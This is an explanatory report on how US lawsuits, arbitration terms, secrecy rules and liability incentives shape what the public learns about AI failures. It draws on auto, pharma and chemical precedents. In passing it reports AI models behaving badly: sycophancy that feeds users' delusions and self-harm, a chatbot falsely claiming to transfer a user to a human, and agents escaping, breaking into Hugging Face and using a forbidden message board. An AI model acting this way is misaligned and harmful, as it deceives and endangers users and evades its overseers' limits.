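In September, Florida asked for a narrower order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida's request may have given OpenAI a reason to continue the pause, but the company was already holding back some model work in August, before Florida's request or LASST's suit.

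### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law has also prompted developers to write about the risks of agents. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a registration statement describing the main risks to its business. If it leaves out something important, investors can sue without having to prove that the omission was deliberate.

In September 2026, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). In an amended registration statement of 10 November, the company added that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Gabriel Weil proposes making developers carry liability insurance, but if Anthropic is right, that insurance could not cover the worst cases.

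Two days later, the non-profits, which want to stop Anthropic's work, quoted the insurance warning as evidence in their complaint. Anthropic had included the warning partly to protect itself from its investors. OpenAI has also filed to sell shares, so it will probably have to publish similar warnings.

These warnings describe a general risk without identifying which agents have misbehaved or how often. Investors can sometimes push a company to disclose more, because presenting a risk as hypothetical can be misleading when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim of this kind against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a privacy flaw that Google had found and kept quiet about. That ruling gives a developer preparing to sell shares a reason to disclose a serious escape by its agents. In the Google case, however, a newspaper had exposed the flaw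 before the investors sued.

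## What blocks these lawsuits or keeps their findings secret?

Users who sue an AI developer can lose before they see any of its files, and those who get them often have to keep them secret. Most legal obstacles are worse for a large group of users with small losses than for a family suing over a death.

### Agreements not to go to court

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require individual ChatGPT users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area to take nearly all disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the claim instead of a judge or jury. The terms also prohibit class actions. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but few will be thinking about a lawsuit that early.

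Arbitration is a poor way to expose a failure scattered across many users. Hearings are private, and claimants usually get much less discovery than they would in court. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, OpenAI's terms divide them into batches of up to 50. Ten thousand users would need at least 200 batches, each with its own hearing. A user who wants an order protecting the public can ask a court for it, but only after arbitrating everything else.

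Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), by contrast, let users go to court and do not prohibit class actions. Character.AI's terms are closer to OpenAI's, according to Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category*.

| | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Arbitration | Arbitration | Courts in San Francisco |
| Class actions | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
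| Time to opt out of arbitration | 30 days | 30 days | No need |
| Most the company agrees to pay, where the law allows a limit | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100, the company argued in one case | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Source | OpenAI | Terms.Law; Futurism on the limit | Anthropic |

Three parents testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *US Senate Hearing on "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots"*). One of them, a mother using the name Jane Doe (not the stalking victim who later sued OpenAI), had brought the case behind Character.AI's $100 figure. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that her suit had moved to arbitration. She said Character.AI was holding her son to terms he had "supposedly signed" at 15.

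These clauses stop fewer injury suits than one might expect. Many states let minors cancel contracts. In California, a child's agreement generally does not bind parents who sue over their own loss after the child's death. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, that company may never have accepted the developer's terms.

Even adult users may not have validly agreed to the terms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* explains that a company must give notice of its terms and the user must do something to accept them. ChatGPT's homepage stated that anyone who sent a message accepted the terms, but the law firm points out that users could send one without reading that line. A proposed class action filed in May 2026 may test whether this was enough. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI let third parties collect what users typed and seeks $5,000 per violation, so a million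 users with one violation each could claim $5 billion in court.

In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force a different group of ChatGPT users into arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. OpenAI would have a stronger argument for arbitration than Microsoft because the terms are OpenAI's own.

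### Who has been hurt enough to sue

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the false label. The others had the same label in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it.

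Users of a chatbot with a dangerous flaw could be in the second group if the flaw had not yet harmed them. In November 2024, a judge used similar reasoning to dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet. They alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and other details from articles before training on them. The judge found no concrete injury because there was no evidence that ChatGPT had then passed the articles on to anyone. Such evidence may exist only in the developer's logs, which plaintiffs usually can't demand until they have shown standing.

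Paying subscribers can argue that they overpaid for a defective product, but most people use ChatGPT for free. State courts have their own rules. In California, for example, LASST and the Irreplaceable Education Fund must show that they lost money or property.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the California suits accusing social media companies of addicting children, has allowed claims about how a platform works but not about the posts it carries. Her main ruling, *Ruling on Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), let a negligence claim proceed because the plaintiffs blamed features such as "likes" delivered on an unpredictable schedule to keep children coming back.

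It is not always easy to separate claims about a product's design from claims about other people's posts. The *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) cites the judge's earlier finding that some allegations could be read as blaming the companies for other people's posts. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that a year later she let experts testify if they concentrated on design. In November 2025 she sent three test cases to trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, Goldman (2024) "vigorously" disagrees with letting the social media suits past Section 230 and wonders whether the rulings will survive an appeal.

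Section 230 should give chatbot plaintiffs less trouble, because a chatbot writes its own answers. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls a Section 230 defence "highly unlikely" to succeed. The defence might be stronger if the chatbot had only repeated a web page. No court appears to have settled whether Section 230 applies in a suit over chatbot harm.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech could be a bigger problem, since it can limit damages in private lawsuits as well as government censorship. In Megan Garcia's suit, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. This was an early ruling by one trial court, and the case settled before a higher court could review it.

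If other courts treat chatbot answers as speech, suits over flattery may be weakened most, because praise is usually an opinion. Suits over false advertising would be safer, because the First Amendment does not protect a company that misleads customers about what it is selling.

### Product or service

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability, where a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness.

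The judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI's app as a product for the claims about its design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) adds that the judge also let claims proceed against Google as a component maker, because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app. Kuhl decided that social media platforms are not products, so California judges who want to side with OpenAI have a local ruling to follow.

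National Law Review says a ruling for OpenAI on this point would be "dispositive", but that seems too strong, because the families also allege negligence, and Kuhl's cases reached trial on that claim. Negligence would be harder to prove, but the families would have more reason to ask what OpenAI's staff had known. The public might therefore learn more from a negligence trial than from one about the product alone.

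Families who win this argument must still show a defect. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, whose parents allege that OpenAI could have made a safer chatbot that ended conversations about self-harm. Developers may reply that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. Comparing answers from two versions of a model would partly avoid this problem.

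Some states also require physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a New York federal ruling that dismissed gambling-addiction claims against DraftKings on this ground. A user who spent months in a delusion but had no physical injury might lose there for the same reason.

### What caused a death

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Most now allow exceptions, such as when the carelessness caused an impulse the person could not control. No jury appears to have applied these rules to a chatbot yet.

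A family must also rule out other explanations for the harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in the social media cases argued in September 2026 about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. AI developers will probably look for similar evidence, and some families may settle to avoid having their child's medical records read out in court.

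A failure could kill many people without giving any of their families a winning case. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people in some group die by suicide each year, and a sycophantic chatbot raises this to 15. If 10 million of them use it, the chatbot causes 500 deaths a year. But 1,000 others would have died anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death is only one in three. A plaintiff has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. None of the 1,500 families could therefore win on these statistics alone. They would need evidence from the conversation that the chatbot had made a difference.

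A regulator could act on the 500 deaths without deciding which they were.

### When every user got a different answer

In a class action for damages, shared questions most easily outweigh individual ones when the company told everyone the same thing. *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* (Konnath, 2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic's pricier plans offered far less than the advertised five or 20 times the usage of cheaper ones. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes another, which alleges that OpenAI misled users about how private their conversations were.

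In such a case, the judge does not need to read anybody's conversations, because the main question is whether the statement would have misled a reasonable customer, and the answer is the same for the whole class. The damages can also be the same for everyone. If subscribers paid $20 for something worth $15 without the promised feature, each lost $5.

A single trial would save little time in a suit over what a chatbot told each user, because the developer has a right to contest each person's account of the conversation and the harm.

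Suits over a design choice raise both shared and individual questions. Whether a new training score made GPT-4o more flattering is the same question for everyone who used that version, but whether the flattery harmed them depends on the user. A judge can certify a class to answer only the shared question and leave the injuries for later. The lawyers would have to define the class by version and date, and the worst version of GPT-4o was in use for only four days.

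Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message saying it was transferring the conversation to a human when it was not. This claim might suit a class action better, because if thousands of users got much the same message, they could sue over one false statement. It could also be an alignment failure, if the model had learned in training to offer a transfer it could not make.

Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have good reason to present misbehaviour as a broken promise. According to Bernard and Hendrix, eight states did this when they sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". To prove such a claim, a class would need evidence of how the chatbot behaved with many users, so discovery could be almost as revealing as in a suit over the conversations themselves. A suit over a subscription's usage limits would reveal much less.

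### How findings stay hidden

Even plaintiffs who get past all of this may reveal little to the public. Garcia testified at the Senate hearing that Character.AI had called her son's last messages trade secrets and that she had not been allowed to see them. She settled four months later. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that her settlement and the related ones covered individual families rather than a class. A judge has to review the terms of a class settlement in public, but adults who settle their own claims can usually keep the terms private.

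In large cases, a single protective order commonly covers all of discovery and lets the company choose which documents to mark confidential. The plaintiffs can challenge those choices, but lawyers with 30,000 documents to read have little reason to argue over documents they don't need.

Documents are more likely to become public when someone uses them to argue the merits. The public has a right to see most court records, and a California judge can seal one only after finding an interest that overrides that right. But this rule does not cover documents that stay in the lawyers' files. If the parties settle before either side asks for a ruling on the evidence, the most important memo in the case may never enter the court record.

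Estimates of how common secrecy is depend on what researchers count. In 2004 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, reported finding sealed settlements in 1,270 of about 289,000 civil cases, or one in 227. In 97% of those cases, the public could still read the complaint. But most settlements are private contracts that nobody files with a court, so the study could not count them.

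In 2019, Reuters looked at secrecy in evidence rather than settlements and found much more of it. Reporters examined the 115 largest groups of federal defective-product suits from the previous 20 years, which contained nearly 250,000 individual suits. In about half of the groups, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety, and in 85% of those they had not explained why. Sealing might be less common in ordinary cases, but a coordinated proceeding over a popular chatbot would look more like the cases Reuters studied.

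### What secrecy has cost

One of Reuters' main examples was the painkiller OxyContin. West Virginia sued its maker, Purdue Pharma, in 2001 and obtained internal records of how the company marketed the drug. The judge kept them sealed, and Purdue settled for $10 million in 2004, shortly before the trial. Doctors went on prescribing OxyContin without seeing that evidence. Nobody can say how many deaths earlier publication would have prevented, since people already knew the drug was addictive and many doctors might have ignored the documents.

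Plaintiffs' lawyers, like companies, can benefit from secrecy. The New York Times reported in 2001 that lawyers suing over Firestone tyres had noticed by 1996 that the tyres were failing in a pattern on Ford Explorers, but did not tell regulators for four years. They feared that an official inquiry might find no defect and ruin their cases. Most of the deaths later linked to the tyres occurred after 1996. GM's ignition switch was a milder example because the Meltons' lawyer did alert regulators, though only after GM had begun its recall.

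Plaintiffs can also get more money by agreeing to keep a settlement confidential. If a developer would pay a family $2 million in a public settlement and $3 million in a confidential one, the family gives up $1 million by insisting on disclosure, which mostly benefits other people. The Tesla plaintiffs who refused a confidential settlement were unusual.

### The social media documents

Some internal documents did come to light in the social media cases. In November 2025, a filing by school districts suing in federal court became public, and it quoted the companies' internal papers at length. The federal suit was important to this disclosure because Judge Kuhl had dismissed similar claims by school districts in state court.

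According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts alleged that Meta then ended the research and kept the results to itself. Meta replied that it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. Reporters and scientists could debate Meta's explanation only once the study was no longer secret.

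Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, revealed that the company had worrying research before the suits did, by leaking thousands of pages in 2021. Many of the suits followed, and discovery added studies and messages she had not published, as well as sworn testimony from executives.

In March 2026, the first jury in Kuhl's cases found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In August, Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general that Bernard and Hendrix call "landmark". The documents probably helped, but the states had also investigated Meta themselves, so it is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the private suits.

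The plaintiffs in these cases were also unusually hard to silence, because a company could not buy confidentiality from thousands of families, hundreds of school districts and most of the states all at once. OpenAI faces far fewer coordinated suits, 33 in total, although nine states are also suing it over ChatGPT's safety.

### What could safely be published

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret, including users' privacy and trade secrets, which they already cite when they object to discovery. A report on how an AI agent escaped might also describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed.

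Privacy, security and trade secrets rarely justify hiding how often a model failed. A court could publish the rate at which a chatbot encouraged delusions without releasing any conversations, and it could describe an agent's escape once engineers had fixed the flaw that allowed it. Training data is a harder case, because the explanation for a failure may itself be the trade secret.

One remedy is a "sunshine in litigation" law, which limits secrecy where public safety is at stake. Texas adopted a court rule in 1990 that presumes records about public health or safety are open, including some settlements and unfiled documents. Florida passed a law the same year against court orders and agreements that conceal a "public hazard". Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal version since the 1990s, but none has passed.

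Such a law might not cover an AI failure. Florida's definition covers something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", so a developer could argue that a model it had already withdrawn was no longer likely to injure anybody, even if the next model had learned the same behaviour.

The law professor Arthur Miller made the main case against these laws in 1991. He argued that courts exist to settle disputes, not to supply the public with information, and that companies hand over documents more readily when they know the documents will stay private. Without that assurance, a developer might contest every request. This is a serious objection to making all discovery material public, but a much weaker objection to sharing it with regulators.

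In 2016, after the GM scandal, NHTSA recommended that protective orders and settlements always let the parties give it safety information, but it could not require this. A judge handling chatbot suits could write the same exception into a protective order, naming the state attorney general or the FTC. The regulator would get the evidence years before a trial and could keep trade secrets confidential. But users would still depend on the regulator to act, and NHTSA failed to act on the information it already had about GM's ignition switch.

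A judge can also appoint an independent expert and publish the findings. In 1996 the federal judge overseeing thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. They reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused diseases of the immune system, which undermined many of the plaintiffs' claims. An expert with access to a developer's logs and stored models could report how often a failure had occurred, whether it got worse in long conversations and whether a later version had fixed it. The report might clear the developer, and it would be more credible than anything either side had paid for. But the judge would have to order it before the parties settled, because a court normally has no reason to request a report after a settlement.

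## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers look less and write less down?

The threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from studying its own product, because the results may help injured people sue. GM trained its engineers to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in their reports. The evidence on AI developers is more mixed. Plaintiffs have used developers' reports against them, but OpenAI has continued to publish reports.

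### Why a company might prefer not to know

Wagner (2004) argued in *Commons Ignorance* that companies have good financial reasons not to study the harm that their pollution and products might do. Safety research costs money, and customers seldom reward it because they can't check or compare companies' claims. Bad results also hurt a company more than good results help it. A chemical that doesn't give rats cancer may still be dangerous in some other way, but one that does is a problem for the company even if the risk to people is uncertain.

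Liability law also gives companies a reason not to research whether their products cause harm. An injured person usually has to prove that the product caused the injury, and she will probably lose if nobody has done the research. If the company has done it, her lawyers can demand it in discovery. Companies also have less reason to do research because competitors can use it for free once it is published.

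Wagner cites estimates from the late 1990s that basic safety data were missing for between a third and 71% of the chemicals produced in the largest amounts. The lowest estimate came from the industry's own trade association. The missing data fit her theory, though weak regulation could also explain them. She also describes companies that ignored warnings. Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about tampons between 1975 and 1980, but by the time of a trial it had not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infections.

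But knowing less about a product's risks does not always help a company. Merrell Dow did little safety testing of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, which contributed to its early losses in court. Later research suggested that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all. Better testing might have saved the company a lot of money.

### Whether to test, record and publish

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new chatbot feeds delusions in very long conversations. A test would cost $2 million and a fix another $5 million. If the flaw exists and the developer does nothing, it expects to pay $20 million for each year's harm to users.

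Before launch, testing costs $2 million plus 30% of $5 million, or $3.5 million on average. Not testing costs 30% of $20 million, or $6 million on average. The threat of lawsuits therefore makes the test worthwhile.

Suppose the chatbot has already been in use for a year. If the flaw exists, it has already hurt people, and a test that found it would help them prove it. The developer might then expect to pay them $60 million instead of $20 million. Testing would cost $2 million plus 30% of $65 million, or $21.5 million. Not testing would cost 30% of $40 million, or $12 million, for last year's victims and next year's.

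| | Before launch | After a year in use |
|---|---|---|
| Test, and fix the chatbot if it fails | $3.5 million | $21.5 million |
| Don't test | $6 million | $12 million |

The developer would save $9.5 million by not looking for failures, while the chatbot kept harming people. This is especially worrying for sycophancy, because a failure that takes weeks of conversation to appear is hard to find before launch.

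If the developer does run the test, it has to decide how to record the result. Staff could report it by phone, or the company's lawyers could commission the test and claim that the report is privileged. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers after a data breach, partly for this reason. But in 2020 a federal judge made Capital One hand over such a report because the bank would have needed one for business reasons anyway.

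Keeping results out of the files also hurts the company, because engineers who join later cannot learn from those results. GM, for example, changed its ignition switch without recording the change, which misled the company's own investigators. AI developers would find it harder to avoid creating records, since their systems log conversations and test runs automatically. They could more easily avoid writing down what staff thought the logs meant.

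Publishing findings is the riskiest step legally. It could help users protect themselves and prompt other developers to check their models, but users will sue the company that publishes them.

Wagner's argument applies less well to chatbots than to chemicals. Developers already test their models to make better products, and testing for flattery costs far less than testing a new drug, which one estimate from the early 1990s put at $231 million. Outsiders can also run many of the same tests. Her argument is strongest for failures that only the developer could find, such as those in users' private conversations or in unreleased agents.

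### GM's words to avoid

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), which settled the regulator's investigation of GM's late recall, reproduces slides from a GM training session in January 2008. In the slides, GM told engineers to "write smart" and listed "judgment words" to keep out of reports. The list included lurid terms such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque" (after a doctor who helped patients die), but also ordinary words that an engineer might need, such as "dangerous", "defect", "failure" and "safety". GM suggested writing "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

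Some of this was good advice, since "Visible crack 25mm long" gives an engineer more information than "failed". But the slides also discouraged comments such as "Dangerous... almost caused accident", which would help a manager with hundreds of reports decide which to read first. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, complained that employees needed the forbidden words to alert their superiors. GM paid a $35 million fine, then the maximum, and agreed to disavow the advice in future training.

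One slide comes close to giving an example of Wagner's theory. It quotes a 1999 memo by a DaimlerChrysler safety manager about a survey NHTSA wanted on why parked vehicles were slipping into reverse. The manager warned that the survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". He or she treated the fear of lawsuits as a reason not to collect data, and GM then used the memo to teach its engineers to be careful what they wrote.

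Valukas, who investigated the recall for GM, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. He could not find a lawyer who had given that instruction or a document containing it. The belief had apparently spread by rumour, so employees may avoid taking notes even if no lawyer tells them to.

GM's lawyers also took a leading role in the unsuccessful 2012 and 2013 inquiries into the switch, according to Business Standard. Flowers (2015), whose firm represents plaintiffs, reports in *GM's "unprecedented steps" to "withhold information"* that NHTSA found GM often gave very little information in answer to its questions and sometimes claimed legal privilege.

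The training cannot explain why GM misjudged the switch, since that happened years earlier. Lawsuits also put pressure on GM to investigate, because the lawyers defending it repeatedly warned that the cars had a defect. Regulation can encourage careful wording too. Flowers reports that some carmakers wrote "strange odor" to keep an incident out of the regulator's category for fires. A law such as California's SB 53 could have a similar effect, because whether a developer must report an incident depends partly on how its staff describe it.

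### What AI developers have done

AI developers have some reason to fear that what they disclose will be used against them in lawsuits. The non-profits suing over the Hugging Face break-in and other risks from agents drew much of their material from public sources, including the developers' own reports and warnings. They would have had less material if the companies had published less.

Even so, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI released its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. It published its unusually frank report on the break-in after 15 states publicly demanded answers. The threat of shareholder suits also seems to make companies disclose more. But a company may publish what is likely to come out anyway and keep quiet about the rest. California alleges that OpenAI refused to describe every incident it knew of.

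Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a developer has dropped a test or softened a report for legal reasons, because the developer is unlikely to announce it and privilege would usually cover its lawyers' advice. The people suing over GPT-4o could ask why OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, but it may well be that nobody thought one was necessary.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

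Lawsuits could also discourage developers from cooperating on safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and strengthen their safety measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

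Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

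Amodei had expected this problem, and in his essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

The suit was still at an early stage in October, when no judge had certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). It may fail, because the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives can like the same idea without agreeing to act on it. But the companies could not defend themselves simply by saying that they meant to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from a society of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

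Sharing test results is different from agreeing to slow down. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for sycophancy and other problems, then published the results. A cautious lawyer might still advise against such contact while the suit continues, since a company that loses an antitrust case pays triple damages. Discovery could also reveal the companies' private conversations about dangerous models. The public might learn a lot from that, but executives would probably be more guarded with each other afterward.

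### Making the company pay for research

*The Knowledge Remedy* (Lahav, 2020) proposes that if companies avoid research because of lawsuits, judges could order them to pay for it. The proposal is based partly on the case of a DuPont factory in West Virginia that polluted local drinking water.

Earl Tennant, a farmer, sued DuPont in 1999 because his cows were dying. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, discovered that the company had been dumping a chemical called C8, used to make Teflon, and had known since the 1980s that it might cause cancer. DuPont had discussed the risks but decided not to study them further. Residents then brought a class action, but they could not prove what C8 did to people. The best evidence on birth defects came from seven women who worked at the factory, and two of their children had such defects.

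The residents' settlement with DuPont set aside $107 million for research. Scientists collected blood samples and information from about 69,000 people. If they found a "probable link" between C8 and a disease, DuPont would accept in later suits that C8 could cause that disease. If they found none, the residents would give up their claims. The scientists found probable links to several diseases, and about 3,500 people sued.

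Lahav would let a judge order such research without a settlement if there was evidence of wrongdoing and the plaintiffs could not get the proof they needed. Under this proposal, a judge in the GPT-4o cases could make OpenAI pay independent researchers to study whether the model had made users ill. The families could not afford such a study, and the company has little reason to fund one voluntarily.

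Independent testing would be essential. In an earlier pollution case that Lahav describes, Harvey Aluminum presented a court with test results that seemed to show lower emissions from its plant, but it had run the tests during a month when the plant was shut.

The main drawback is delay. The C8 scientists finished in 2012, seven years after the settlement, and a chatbot might go through several versions in that time. Lahav also accepts that companies might put off research until a judge ordered it. The remedy cannot help with a failure nobody has noticed, because somebody must already have evidence of danger.

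The law professor John Goldberg raises a more basic objection in a review for Jotwell. Courts normally order a remedy after a plaintiff has proved a wrong, but Lahav's plaintiffs need the research because they can't yet prove one. He thinks she may really be arguing for a new legal right. When the trial judge in the C8 case ordered DuPont to pay for blood tests, a higher court overruled him because each side normally pays for its own evidence.

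### Penalties for not testing or not keeping records

Wagner's own solution, which Lahav describes, is to make it easier to win a lawsuit against a company that has not tested its product enough. An independent panel or a court would set a minimum standard of testing. If a company had not met it, a plaintiff would only have to show that the product could plausibly have caused her injury, and the court would then presume that it had. The ordinary rules would apply to a company that had done the tests. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) later built on Lahav's idea and argued that the law should make companies investigate widespread harms they have chosen not to study.

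This could make testing the cheaper choice instead. If the developer expected to pay last year's victims $60 million whether or not it tested, not testing would cost 30% of $80 million, or $24 million, while testing would still cost $21.5 million.

Lahav thinks a duty to test would work better than her own remedy, but she found no American court that had recognised such a duty. It would also make some companies pay for harm they did not cause. Merrell Dow, for example, might have lost many more Bendectin cases under it, although the drug was probably harmless. For AI, the panel would have to keep adding tests as new failures appeared, and developers might do only the tests on its list.

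Courts can already penalise a company for destroying evidence, but this does not help when nobody ran the test or took notes. Some state courts go further and make a defendant that destroyed important records, even carelessly, prove that it was not negligent and did not cause the injury. Legislators could list the records AI developers must keep, such as test results and old versions of models, and apply the same rule when any were missing. That would also discourage self-deleting messages like those xAI allegedly used. But if the list included users' conversations, developers would have to keep sensitive material that hackers might steal.

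Someone also has to make sure staff keep the records. By 1986 New York's police had a form for recording street stops, but officers often didn't fill it in. In 2003 the city settled a suit over racial profiling by promising to collect the data properly. The state's attorney general later used the data in a report on racial disparities in stops.

### Confidential reports, as in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

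Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

A similar system for AI could collect failures that look trivial to each developer but form a pattern across several. An OpenAI employee who saw an agent using the forbidden message board in May 2026 could have reported it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But removing names would protect developers less than it protects pilots, because there are so few leading AI companies that most readers in the industry could probably have guessed whose agent it was.

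The aviation system mainly protects individuals from their regulator and does not stop victims from suing an airline. Developers worried about lawsuits would want something closer to a 2005 federal law that keeps reports hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations out of most lawsuits. Patients can still get their medical records under that law.

If the protection were too broad, a developer could send its most damaging memos to the reporting body just to keep them from plaintiffs. A narrower rule would protect only the report and leave the logs, test results and earlier staff messages open to discovery. Victims could still prove their claims, but developers would have less reason to report a failure that nobody outside the company had noticed.
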